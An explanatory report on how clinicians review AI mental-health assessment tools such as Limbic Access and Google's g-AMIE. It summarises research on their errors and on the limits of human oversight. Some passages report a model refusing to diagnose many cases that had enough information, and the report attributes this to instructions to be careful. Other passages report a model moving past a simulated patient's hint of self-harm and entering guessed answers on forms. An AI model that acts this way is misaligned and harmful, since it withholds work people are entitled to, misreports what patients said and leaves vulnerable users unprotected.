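# Human review of AI mental-health assessments: clinicians, users and responsibility for errors

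## How AI mental-health assessments work and where people can check them

A mental-health assessment is the conversation in which a health service works out which symptoms a person has, how severe they are, whether the person is in danger, and what should happen next. The next step may be therapy, a referral elsewhere or sometimes an ambulance. Therapy, by contrast, is meant to make the person better. In practice the two overlap, because clinicians also build rapport by going over symptoms and history, as Miner, Shah and colleagues observed in *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (2019). But an assessment ends in a finding about the person that other people act on, and somebody can check whether that finding is right.

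Some services now use software for part of this work. An AI assessment tool talks with a user to gather symptoms, estimate risk or suggest a likely problem. Therapy chatbots are a separate kind of product, though the same company may sell both. Limbic, a London firm, makes an assessment tool, Limbic Access, and a therapy app, Limbic Care. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes the app, which uses language models to guide people through therapeutic exercises and offer emotional support. Evidence about how people review therapy chatbots may help explain how they review assessment tools, but it does not automatically apply.

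Almost every tool of this sort uses two questionnaires. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) measures depression with nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27; the ninth asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. The Generalised Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) measures anxiety with seven questions scored the same way, for a total of 0 to 21. Both totals are simple sums of the answers the person chose to give. According to the trial registration reproduced in MedPath's *Evaluate Treatment Outcomes For AI-Enabled Information Collection Tool For Clinical Assessments*, a patient counts as recovered only if the score has improved after treatment and is below 10 on the PHQ-9 or below 8 on the GAD-7.

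### One referral, from chat to interview

The best-documented example comes from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression, which received 1.83 million referrals in 2023/24. That figure and much of what follows come from *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) by NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments and technologies. NICE evaluated Limbic Access and similar tools that year, and put the share of Talking Therapies services using Limbic Access at about 40%. Limbic claims 45%, and says that it has "delivered clinical assessments" for more than 500,000 patients. That phrase overstates the tool's role, because a clinician still has to assess each patient.

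Limbic Access is a Class IIa medical device under UK rules. Roughly, software that processes patient data as an aid to diagnosis can be in the lower Class I, while software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in Class IIa. A rival tool, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, is in Class I. Limbic Access was also in Class I until January 2023, and that earlier version used no machine learning. It asked pre-set questions and passed on the answers. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), a study written mostly by Limbic staff, evaluated the earlier version, although most of the pathway it describes is still in place.

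A man who visits his local service's website late at night might be met by a chatbot. It first asks his age and where his family doctor practises, because each service covers a particular area and age range. If he falls outside them, the chatbot directs him elsewhere; his symptoms play no part at this stage. If he is eligible, he gives his contact details and some facts about himself, and the service then has the minimum it needs for a referral.

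At this point the chatbot asks whether he would like to add clinical information. In the study by Rollwage and colleagues, about 97% of users agreed. The other 3% went through to the service with little more than their personal details, so the tool had assessed almost nothing about them.

The man agrees. He describes his problem in his own words and completes the PHQ-9, the GAD-7, some screening questions and a short scale about how much his difficulties interfere with work and social life. Suppose he scores 14 for depression and 12 for anxiety, and writes that he dreads meetings because he feels everyone is watching him. A machine-learning model uses the free text and the scores to assign a probability to each of eight diagnostic categories, then ranks them, and the top two determine the next step. According to the Health Research Authority's *Limbic*, the official summary of a randomised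 trial of the tool, the chatbot can then invite the user to complete up to two short extra questionnaires. If the model ranks depression first and social anxiety second, the man might get one about social anxiety.

The figure that Limbic has advertised most is also based on this ranking. HIT Consultant's *Health tech start-up achieves world-first certification for AI mental health chatbot* (2023), a trade-press report of the company's announcement, states in its headline that the chatbot "diagnoses disorders with 93% accuracy". In the company research that NICE reviewed, which covered 18,278 past cases, 2,557 prospective ones and 890 from live use, a prediction counted as accurate if the actual diagnosis was anywhere in the top two. If the man turns out to have social anxiety and the model ranked it second, behind depression, the prediction still counts as accurate. This seems a fair test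 of whether the software picks useful extra questionnaires, but it is much weaker than naming the right disorder 93% of the time.

If the man's answers had pointed to acute danger, such as an intention to kill himself, the chatbot would have directed him to emergency services at once and sent a "crisis alert" to the service. Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026), again mostly company staff, describe this procedure in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

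Otherwise the software writes a report into his electronic health record. According to Mircea and colleagues, the report begins with a label identifying the referral as Limbic's, along with the risk level. It then lists the model's suggested primary and secondary problems, what the user hopes to get from the service, the conditions for which his scores cross a clinical threshold, and the condition he named as his main concern. The model's opinion therefore appears before the user's own. The report also gives some of the reasons for its conclusions. For risk, it gives the score on the ninth PHQ-9 question, any worrying words the software found in the free text, and whether the user said he could keep himself safe. For each potential diagnosis, it gives a reason, such as a score above a certain level on one of the extra questionnaires.

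A clinician then interviews him, often by telephone and generally for 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician verifies the referral information, asks the programme's own screening questions, and discusses his circumstances and what he wants from therapy before settling on a "problem descriptor", the diagnosis-like label that guides the choice of treatment. If more than two weeks have passed since the chat, he should answer the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 again. The clinician may discuss the case with a senior colleague before recommending anything, and there is sometimes a second interview. Many of these interviewers are Psychological Wellbeing Practitioners, whose training is fairly short. Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 of them and found that about nine in ten had been in post for less than five years.

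Most of the questions in Limbic Access have fixed wording, most of the answers are numbers or ticks, and the model selects from a short list of diagnoses. A tool built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can instead open with "What has been going on?", base each further question on the last reply, and write up an impression at the end. Clinicians' interviews vary in the same way, from tightly structured sets of questions to conversations that develop as the clinician sees fit.

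A clinician who has the man's PHQ-9 answers can check the score in a few seconds by adding them up again. After a free conversation, there may be no score to recalculate, so the clinician has to read the full transcript and judge the user's answers as well as what the software asked and didn't ask.

### Where a person can step in

People can first check the tool before launch, on cases where nobody's care depends on the outcome. The auditing firm SGS reviewed evidence from more than 60,000 referrals for the Class IIa certification, HIT Consultant reported. Limbic also ran two rounds of usability tests in 2022. In the first, 16 people already in therapy tried a demonstration version as if referring themselves, and 15 clinicians gave interviews. In the second, 40 clinicians who screen referrals every day read 40 example referrals. The model had chosen the right extra questionnaire for half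 of the referrals and the wrong one for the rest. Limbic told NICE that the model's suggestions did not appear to bias the clinicians' decisions.

During the conversation, the user is often the only person there. They can change or rephrase an answer if the software allows it, and they may notice that a question has missed the point. A crisis alert can bring in staff. A service could also pay people to monitor conversations live, but if the tool is always available, it would need monitors around the clock.

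The next point at which a person can check the assessment is after the tool produces its report and before anyone acts on it. Under the Talking Therapies manual, staff may not assign a problem descriptor until a clinician has carried out a full assessment, so NICE left the tool's suggested diagnoses out of its evaluation. Services must follow this rule, but the software does not enforce it. NICE's scoping document records that some areas had been using digital tools to bypass the assessment interview and start people directly on digital therapy, in breach of the manual.

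Even where services follow the manual, they use part of the result before the interview. Everyturn Mental Health, the provider that Rollwage and colleagues studied, used the scores to sort people by severity and to decide how long each appointment should be, with shorter slots for milder cases. At one service using Wysa's tool, 91% of people who completed all the clinical questions got a 30-minute appointment instead of the standard 60 minutes. The first person to read the result is not always a clinician. Experts who advised NICE's assessors said that in some services a health professional screens each referral, in others an administrator does so and passes on anything alarming, and in others nobody judges risk or suitability until the interview. The claim that a clinician checks the result "before it is used" may therefore be true of some uses and not others.

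Finally, people can check assessments afterwards by reading old transcripts or by comparing the tool's conclusions with what later happened to the user. Limbic's randomised trial compares the diagnosis made at the first interview with the diagnosis at the end of treatment. The Health Research Authority's *Conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy* summarises a further evaluation, which links the referral data to the services' own records up to the end of treatment. Comparisons like these can expose a pattern of errors across thousands of users without anyone reading the conversations, but they come too late to help the man in the example.

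### Who might do the checking, and how much of it

The treating clinician, the professional who is or will be responsible for the user's care, is the obvious person to check an AI assessment. In Talking Therapies, this clinician meets the user anyway. A quality reviewer is a clinician or trained employee who reads conversations to judge the tool and does not treat the user. Quality reviewers may work for the service that offers the tool to the public or for the developer that built it.

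The user could also review the assessment, and is the only one who knows what he meant. People with lived experience, who have had mental-health problems or used such services, can examine a tool's questions and wording without being the subject of the assessment, much as the 16 therapy patients did in Limbic's tests. The developer's other staff, such as engineers and researchers, can look for errors across many services at once and change the software when they find them.

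Well before the current tools existed, Miner and colleagues described four ways of combining conversational AI with human care. In the first, humans do everything. In the second, a human delivers the care while software listens and picks out symptoms or other clinically relevant details. In the third, patients talk directly to the AI, and a clinician either delegates specific tasks to it or supervises the conversations. In the fourth, the AI works with no expectation of human supervision. The paper was mainly about psychotherapy but also covered diagnosis. Miner and colleagues expected the supervised arrangement to widen access only up to a point, because supervisors' time is limited. Limbic Access falls between the second and third arrangements, since the user talks to the software alone and is then interviewed by a human who has the software's report.

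The 2019 scheme does not specify how much the supervising human looks at. Under approval before use, a clinician must accept or change the tool's result for every user before anyone acts on it. Under selective review, people read only some of the conversations, usually afterwards. Conversations may be selected because the software flagged them (for a mention of self-harm, for example), because of their scores, or at random.

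The engineering terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" only roughly match these arrangements. Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, use "in the loop" to mean that a qualified person stays responsible for the patient and that AI alone makes no decision of clinical consequence. They reserve "on the loop" for a possible new profession of people who supervise clinical AI systems. One of their examples of a human in the loop is a care coordinator who briefly reviews a report that the AI has flagged and decides whether to refer the person to a therapist. For users whose reports reach the coordinator, this is approval before use, or close to it. But if the coordinator sees only flagged reports, the service as a whole uses selective review, and nobody reads the conversations in which the AI flagged nothing.

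## What goes wrong in AI assessments and why clinicians are asked to check

Leaving conversations unread does no harm if the tool handled them well. The argument that a clinician should review AI assessments therefore starts from the tools' errors, and it needs four premises:

1. The tools make errors that change what happens to the user.
2. Some of those errors show in the transcript, or come out when somebody interviews the user.
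3. Clinicians recognise the errors when they meet them.
4. Clinicians can still act in time.

If any of these is false, review doesn't protect the user. For example, a clinician who finds an overlooked suicide threat three weeks later may be too late to help, however carefully they read the transcript.

### Dropped warnings and early diagnoses

In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared a language model with clinicians at intake, the first long interview between a psychiatric service and a new patient. They wrote case descriptions and had software play each patient from a bank of about 200 memories. Ten of those memories held the facts that the interviewers were meant to find: family psychiatric history, work, living situation, relationship status, children, earlier psychiatric treatment,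 and use of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and other drugs. Each case also contained a safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm. The simulated patients disclosed thoughts of self-harm only if the interviewer asked directly and carefully, and they played down their substance use when it first came up.

The comparison covers two cases. Six clinicians each did one typed interview of up to 20 minutes. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did ten interviews, and its message limit on each case was the average number the clinicians had sent. GPT-4o also filled in the same form for every transcript, including the clinicians', and the team compared those forms with the facts of the case.

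| | Clinicians (6 sessions) | GPT-4o (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts present in the case that the interview recovered | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Inferences that the interview did not support | 5 of 18 (27.8%) | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| Sessions that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 (50.0%) | 9 of 10 (90.0%) |
| Identified concerns with useful detail about them | 2 of 3 (66.7%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) |

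The model was much better than the clinicians at collecting background. The time limit probably explains some of that gap, since intakes at Johns Hopkins routinely last more than an hour. A clinician who hadn't asked about tobacco after 20 minutes may have been busy with something else.

The 56.8% figure appears to be the share of topics never raised in the interview for which the form still contained a definite answer (21 of 37). Shi and colleagues also write that the model did this 2.5 times as often as the clinicians, but that compares counts per session (21 in ten runs is 2.1 each, and 5 in six sessions is about 0.8). Neither number is an error rate. All of these inferred answers were "no", mostly on topics where "no" is the common answer. All of the clinicians' inferred answers were correct, as were 20 of the model's 21 (95%). Because GPT-4o completed the forms for both groups, it is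 hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the interviews and how much from the form-filling.

A guessed "no" in a health record is a problem even when it is right, because someone reading "No cannabis use" can't tell whether the user denied using cannabis or was never asked.

The safety results are more worrying. In six of the ten runs, the model changed the subject without acknowledging something the simulated patient had disclosed. When asked about thoughts of self-harm in one run, the patient replied "not really", then added that they sometimes just got tired of everything. The model's next question was about concentration. A clinician who met a similar deflection on the same case asked follow-up questions for six turns, covering loss of pleasure, the future, passive thoughts of death, hopelessness and finally the means of self-harm.

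The percentages behind that contrast, 66.7% and 33.3%, count only the sessions that identified the concern. Half of the clinicians' sessions did not. Over all sessions, the clinicians and the model got useful detail at about the same rate, two out of six and three out of ten, and one more interview on either side could change the comparison. The model, GPT-4o, is also old by now, although hospitals don't always use the newest one, and GPT-4o was among the models that Johns Hopkins staff could use in the institution's secure system. The study does show that a model can ask the right question, get a troubling answer and move on to the next question on its list.

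Another error is to name a disorder before there is enough information to diagnose it. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a test for this called Safe-Psych, using 1,048 anonymised notes from one psychiatric hospital in Romania. They divided each note into up to five sections, in this order: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's tests and other relevant illnesses. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which they could make a diagnosis, or recorded that the whole note was not enough. A model could then diagnose, ask for more information or decline.

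Most of the nine models tested diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered to have insufficient information, even with the whole note and explicit permission to decline. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious with those cases, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. Telling a model to be careful seems mostly to have replaced unsupported diagnoses with unnecessary refusals.

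The models behaved similarly when they saw the notes one section at a time. When not instructed to ask questions, GPT-5.4 asked for more information after the first section in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it. The models' premature diagnoses were also less accurate than the ones they made on time. The figures on declining come from a small number of cases, because only 9% of the notes were insufficient. Clinicians wrote the notes, so the test measures how models judge evidence that someone else has gathered.

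In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had software gather information from real people. Their tool, PsyCIDRA, has two agents. One interviews the user, and the other reads the transcript and proposes up to three diagnoses from the World Health Organization's classification, or none. For comparison, the team gave the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Terra, both jobs with much simpler instructions.

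The participants were 101 adult volunteers in Iran, who chatted in Persian for up to 16 exchanges, roughly half with each interviewer. Both diagnosing programs and two psychologists then read all 101 transcripts. The psychologists did not see the programs' reports and settled their disagreements by discussion. They proposed a diagnostic hypothesis for 43 people and withheld one for 58. PsyCIDRA's diagnosing agent issued 61 hypotheses, and the simply instructed model issued 74.

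The gap is most striking among the 65 participants who reported no professional diagnosis. The psychologists issued hypotheses for 21 of them, PsyCIDRA's agent for 34 and the simpler version for 45. The programs' 13 and 24 additional hypotheses may not all be wrong, because a person without a diagnosis may have a disorder that nobody has assessed. The psychologists withheld a hypothesis when the transcript contained too little evidence as well as when the person's account did not meet the criteria, so withholding one did not mean that they considered the person healthy. For 34 of the 58 people for whom they withheld a hypothesis, at least one psychologist still listed a possible diagnosis.

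The programs and the psychologists had different thresholds for issuing a hypothesis. The programs' instructions let them issue one with low confidence as long as it was a meaningful leading candidate, while the psychologists kept a candidate off the final list if it needed further clarification. The simpler program issued a hypothesis for 31 of the 58 people for whom the psychologists withheld one. In 23 of those 31 cases, its first choice was on a psychologist's own list of possibilities. The first choice was adjustment disorder, a diagnosis for people who are coping badly with a stressful event, in 22 of the 31. So the program often reported a diagnosis that a psychologist had considered but left out of the findings. This can matter a good deal to the user, because the next person to read the report will see the hypothesis.

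### What a positive result is worth

The harm done by a tool that flags a condition too readily depends partly on how common the condition is among its users. Suppose that 1,000 people use a tool and 100 of them (10%) have the condition it looks for. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of the people who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it correctly clears 90% of the people who don't.

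| | Tool reports the condition | Tool reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of this tool's positive results are right (90 out of 180). People without the condition outnumber those with it nine to one, so a 10% error rate among people without it produces as many false alarms as true detections. At the same accuracy, 450 of 500 positive results would be right if half of the users had the condition, and 9 of 108 would be right if one in a hundred had it. A service for depression and anxiety is probably closer to the first case for depression, and closer to the second for something rare such as psychosis.

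This is why a positive result needs checking before anyone treats it as a diagnosis. Suppose a clinician who is as accurate as the tool, and makes mistakes independently of it, examines the 180 people with positive results. The clinician confirms 81 of the 90 real cases and clears 81 of the 90 false alarms. Of the 90 people who still have a positive result, 81 have the condition, so a positive result is now right 90% of the time.

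But the clinician has also wrongly dismissed nine real cases. With the ten that the tool missed, 19 of the 100 people who have the condition now leave without anyone recognising it. A reviewer who gets only flagged reports, such as a care coordinator, would see the 180 and none of the 820, and so could remove false alarms but never find a missed case. The ten missed users are among those 820, about one in every 82 conversations, and nothing in the tool's output distinguishes them from the rest.

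The assumption that the tool and the clinician make unrelated mistakes is also optimistic. If a user has played down their drinking, the tool and a clinician who reads the same transcript are both likely to underestimate it.

### What a transcript shows and what it leaves out

Some errors are easy to see in the transcript. Anyone who reads the Johns Hopkins transcript can see that the patient said something worrying and that the model moved on to the topic of concentration. A reviewer can spot a guessed "no" only by comparing the report with the conversation, because the report doesn't show that the answer was a guess.

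Errors are harder to check when they come from questions the tool never asked. Mohammadi and colleagues had two psychologists score the interviews out of 5 on several skills. For clarity of questions, the simpler interviewer scored 4.55 and PsyCIDRA's scored 4.68. For checking medical causes, substance use and bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, they scored only 3.57 and 3.04. The psychologists could see these gaps, but they never spoke to the volunteers, so they couldn't tell what the volunteers would have said. As Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, experts and software can agree about a transcript when both lack the same important fact. A text chat also leaves out the person's face, voice and movements. Correcting errors like these takes another interview, because more careful reading can't supply the missing information.

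A misunderstanding between a user and a chatbot may not be visible in the text. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) argues that this risk is built into language models. A model produces the reply that is typical given its training data. That reply suits readers who interpret words in the usual way, but some psychiatric patients don't. Most people would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but a person prone to paranoia might read it as a veiled instruction to kill themselves.

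The model can also err in the opposite direction, by interpreting a patient's words as it would anyone else's. Garcia and colleagues imagine a man with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who types that the cartel is after him and asks what he should do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be sensible for most people who wrote this, but it would confirm his delusion. The model cannot check whether the statement is true because it has only his message, with no information about his history or current state of mind and no way to see him.

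Developers could respond by training the model on conversations with psychiatric patients and having it ask more questions. Garcia and colleagues accept that both would help, especially with well-studied patterns of illness, but think the model would still fail when the problem depends on a patient's individual circumstances. Their example is a patient whose paranoia flares up when routines break down. Heavy snow has closed the only nearby shop, the patient fears running out of medication, and the partner who usually calms them is stuck at work. A chatbot that suggests calling the partner may only remind the patient how alone they are. It could ask what is wrong, but a patient in that state may be unable to explain or may not realise which details matter.

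Their examples are about chatbots that give advice. An assessment tool mostly asks questions, but it also relies on the user to take the words as the designers meant them. A man who believes the chatbot reports to his neighbours might answer "not at all" to every question about his symptoms. His depression score would be zero, and a reviewer who checked the sum would find it correct.

If this argument is right, it matters who the reviewer is. A quality reviewer who has never met the man interprets his words with the same ordinary assumptions as the software. A treating clinician who knows his history can tell much better whether there is a cartel. However, the argument rests on imagined cases, and Garcia and colleagues do not estimate how often such misreadings happen. It is also less useful for new users, because no clinician at the service knows them yet, but the clinician who interviews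 them can hear how they sound and ask what they meant.

### Whether clinicians notice, and whether they are in time

The evidence that clinicians recognise a tool's errors is mostly indirect. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians interviewed patients themselves and did not review the model's interviews. In the Romanian and Iranian studies, they read notes or transcripts without seeing the software's conclusion. A reviewer in a real service would have to catch errors in the tool's report, but none of the three teams gave clinicians a wrong report and counted how many caught the mistake.

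The studies do offer some sign that experts can spot bad handling when they read a whole conversation with a checklist. In the Iranian study, both psychologists marked one of PsyCIDRA's 49 interviews for neglecting a crisis, and only one of them marked a second. These were careful readings for research, and a clinician with a full list of appointments may read differently.

How soon a person needs to review an AI assessment depends on what has gone wrong. The interview that NHS Talking Therapies requires leaves time to correct a mistaken label, but suicidal intent late at night needs a faster response. When PsyCIDRA detects urgent danger, it stops the interview, displays a fixed message that refers the person to help, and flags the session for human review. Mohammadi and colleagues recorded the messages and flags, but not how soon anybody responded or whether anyone completed a follow-up.

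Automatic messages like the one Limbic Access sends can go out at night without a clinician, but only if the software detects the danger. If it doesn't, nothing prompts a clinician to read the conversation that night, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the next scheduled contact. Clinician review therefore looks much more dependable for checking diagnoses than for catching emergencies the tool has missed.

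### People who have no clinician

All of this assumes that a clinician is available to check the assessment. *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), a collection of experts' answers published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that more than half of US counties have no psychiatric services and that the country meets only 27.2% of its estimated need for mental health care. Requiring a clinician to review every AI assessment would leave people in those counties with no assessment, when they might otherwise have had an imperfect one.

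The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked its contributors whether there must always be a human in the loop. They were thinking mainly of therapy, but several of their answers apply to assessment. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the first trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, said yes for now. He said the main drawback of oversight is its cost and granted that doing without it would allow the widest reach at the lowest price, but he considered the present risks unacceptable. Hank Greely, who works on the law and ethics of biomedical technology, said it depends. He thought a tool's promoters should have to prove that it does at least as well without a human, and that if they can, nobody should insist on one. He also noted that removing the human might make care both less safe and more accessible.

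Robert Levenson, a psychologist, warned against judging the tools by their worst incidents without asking how often human therapists fail in the same way. He pointed out that human reviewers get tired and lose concentration, so their presence does not guarantee safety. The Johns Hopkins results offer him some support, since clinicians missed the safety concern in half of their sessions.

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, held that a human must always be involved. He expected companies to use the shortage of clinicians as an argument for replacing them with something cheaper. When colleagues tell Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, that "there are no people for these jobs", she answers that the money now going into AI could pay to train them. The report also describes a worry about two-tier care, in which poorer people get only software while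 richer people keep their clinicians. These are good reasons not to accept the shortage as permanent, but they help less when someone needs an assessment this month in a county without a psychiatrist.

Garcia and colleagues take up the same worry and defend caution by arguing that precautions should reflect how severe a harm is as well as how likely. Yet they concede that their snowed-in patient could not have seen a therapist either, and that a chatbot with a limited role might still have been some comfort. They propose releasing such systems in stages, starting under close clinical supervision with people who have mild depression or anxiety, and widening use only as evidence comes in.

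Daniel Barron, who directs a digital research programme at two Boston hospitals, would set the level of human oversight task by task. He would leave low-risk jobs such as booking appointments to the software and require substantial oversight for definitive diagnoses. In limited cases, after validation, he would let AI stand in for a professional where people otherwise have no access to one.

Barron's approach seems the most useful for assessment, because the harm an error does depends on how the service uses the result. If the same 180 positive results came from a place with no clinician, and each person got a self-help guide and advice to see a doctor when they could, the 90 false alarms would do little damage and the other 90 people would get something they would not otherwise have had. If a positive result puts a diagnosis on someone's record or starts them on medication, being wrong half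 the time is indefensible. The ten missed users are a harder problem, because they may take a negative result as a reason to stop looking for help. A tool that no clinician checks should therefore not tell people that they are well.

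## Clinician approval before an assessment is used

A service with clinicians can require one of them to approve every assessment before anyone acts on it. Google has built and tested such a system for general medicine. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), which is named after AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study and, according to the paper, employs all its authors.

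### From conversation to approval

Under the guardrail, the software may take a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. Only a doctor can release either one to the patient.

One software agent holds a text conversation with the patient. It begins with broad questions about the complaint and the patient's medical, family and social background. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has said, asks whether anything is wrong or missing, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

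A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, up to three times. It isn't always obvious what counts as advice. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations agreed only 80% of the time.

After the conversation, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a format doctors use for handing over patients. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses, with reasons) and plan (what to do next). The agent writes the factual parts first and bases the diagnosis on them. It is instructed to enter "N/A" under any heading for which the transcript has no information, which should prevent the guessed "no" answers that GPT-4o put on the forms at Johns Hopkins. Finally, it drafts a message telling the patient the probable diagnosis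 and the next steps.

The doctor sees all of this on one screen, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation. The patient isn't told a diagnosis until the doctor has chosen, which may be hours after the conversation. This delay makes the arrangement practical, because the doctor doesn't have to be available at the same time as the patient. But it would be dangerous for a suicidal user unless a separate alert reached somebody sooner. Several of the doctors who tried the screen also wanted more options, including ways to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance.

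### What the doctor's review added

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated text consultations. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (American professionals who diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision). The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had taken the history, and a separate panel of 19 doctors rated the results.

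| | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered, out of ten per case | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Panel rated the overall result after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
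| Reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. Doctors usually discuss possible diagnoses as they go, but those in the study had to type their questions and withhold their opinions, with no training in doing so. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates clinicians. A version of Gemini, the Google model on which g-AMIE runs, scored whether the leading diagnosis was correct, although the human panel also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

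The last row of the table is the most relevant to approval before use. The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. For the human interviewers, edits helped more often. Some of this may be regression towards the mean, because a change to an already good draft has more room to harm it than to help. The reviewers also had no training in the task, and they may have disagreed with the panel about what makes a good note.

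Review had benefits that diagnostic scores do not measure. In 12.5% of its notes, g-AMIE misreported what the patient had said, a rate similar to that at which the humans misremembered. In one case the software missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the reviewing doctors consistently corrected errors of this kind. They also often added further tests or more urgent care. But the panel considered the final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and its most common complaint was that the doctor had not edited the message properly. The trial therefore suggests that doctors are good at noticing when a note contradicts a transcript, but it gives little reason to think that their approval makes the diagnosis more accurate.

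Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier Google study spent on a whole text consultation. The two times come from separate studies, and the review time excludes any follow-up consultation the reviewer asks for.

Vedadi and colleagues give no results for psychiatric cases, so this evidence doesn't show how the system would handle them. Google and a Boston hospital later tried AMIE with 100 real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) excluded mental-health complaints because the earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for them. One such complaint still came up, because the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit and the patient's actual concern emerged only in the chat.

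Psychiatric cases may also be harder to approve from a screen. If a doctor wrongly approves a stomach ulcer diagnosis, the endoscopy that follows will probably expose the mistake. Depression has no equivalent test, so the next check is usually another conversation.

### Reading the summary or the transcript

The g-AMIE team interviewed ten doctors before designing the screen. All ten wanted a SOAP note, because it lets them grasp a case quickly, and they also wanted easy access to the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues print one of the trial's cases at length, and it shows why both are useful and why they may not be enough.

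The patient, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, mentions that she takes ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, and an ulcer is the correct diagnosis. g-AMIE's summary of the conversation for her includes her diet, her weekend wine and the smoking she gave up two years ago, but not the ibuprofen. The draft message advises her to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol, but doesn't warn her about ibuprofen. The reviewing doctor adds a sensible paragraph about when to go to hospital and approves the message without adding that warning. For the same scenario, the nurse practitioner or physician assistant writes a plan that tells the patient to avoid this family of painkillers.

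Nothing in the message was false, so checking each sentence against the transcript would have revealed no error. The doctor could notice the gap only by reading the transcript and asking what the message should have contained. The same could easily happen in a mental-health assessment. A summary that covers only a user's low mood and poor sleep will look complete, even if the user mentioned halfway through the chat that they stopped taking a mood stabiliser in March.

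A longer summary leaves out less but takes longer to read. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the humans' and took slightly longer to review. Some doctors complained that the patient's history was one large paragraph. If a service keeps lengthening its summaries to prevent omissions, they will eventually take as long to read as the conversation.

Clinicians may read neither the transcript nor the summary. In the Boston study, doctors received both before seeing the patient, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys they reported that they had not had a chance to look at either. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this largely to logistics, because research staff had to email the documents from outside the clinic's record system. This did little harm, since each doctor was about to examine the patient anyway. In a system like g-AMIE, where most patients never speak to the doctor, a doctor who didn't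 read the transcript would have only the summary as evidence for the approval.

Doctors who read the material said in 57% of their surveys that it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the appointment. In interviews, they described moving from gathering information to verifying it. That saves time, but a clinician who asks "I see that you get anxious in meetings, is that right?" may learn less than one who asks what has been going on.

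### Why NICE considered the referral tools low risk

NICE evaluated Limbic Access and Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant in 2025 and concluded in its guidance, HTE30, that the tools are low risk to use while services collect more evidence. The committee's main reason was that the tools only gather information for a healthcare professional, who then makes the clinical judgement. It also cited the companies' statements that their tools do not automatically exclude anyone, the other ways people can still refer themselves, and high user satisfaction.

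Yet clinical and patient experts told the same committee that the algorithms in some of these tools might present information selectively, which could push clinicians towards an inaccurate diagnosis. If they are right, the main reason for calling the tools low risk is weaker, because the more a tool shapes a clinician's view, the less able the clinician is to correct its mistakes. The worry is reasonable because Limbic's report puts the model's opinion first.

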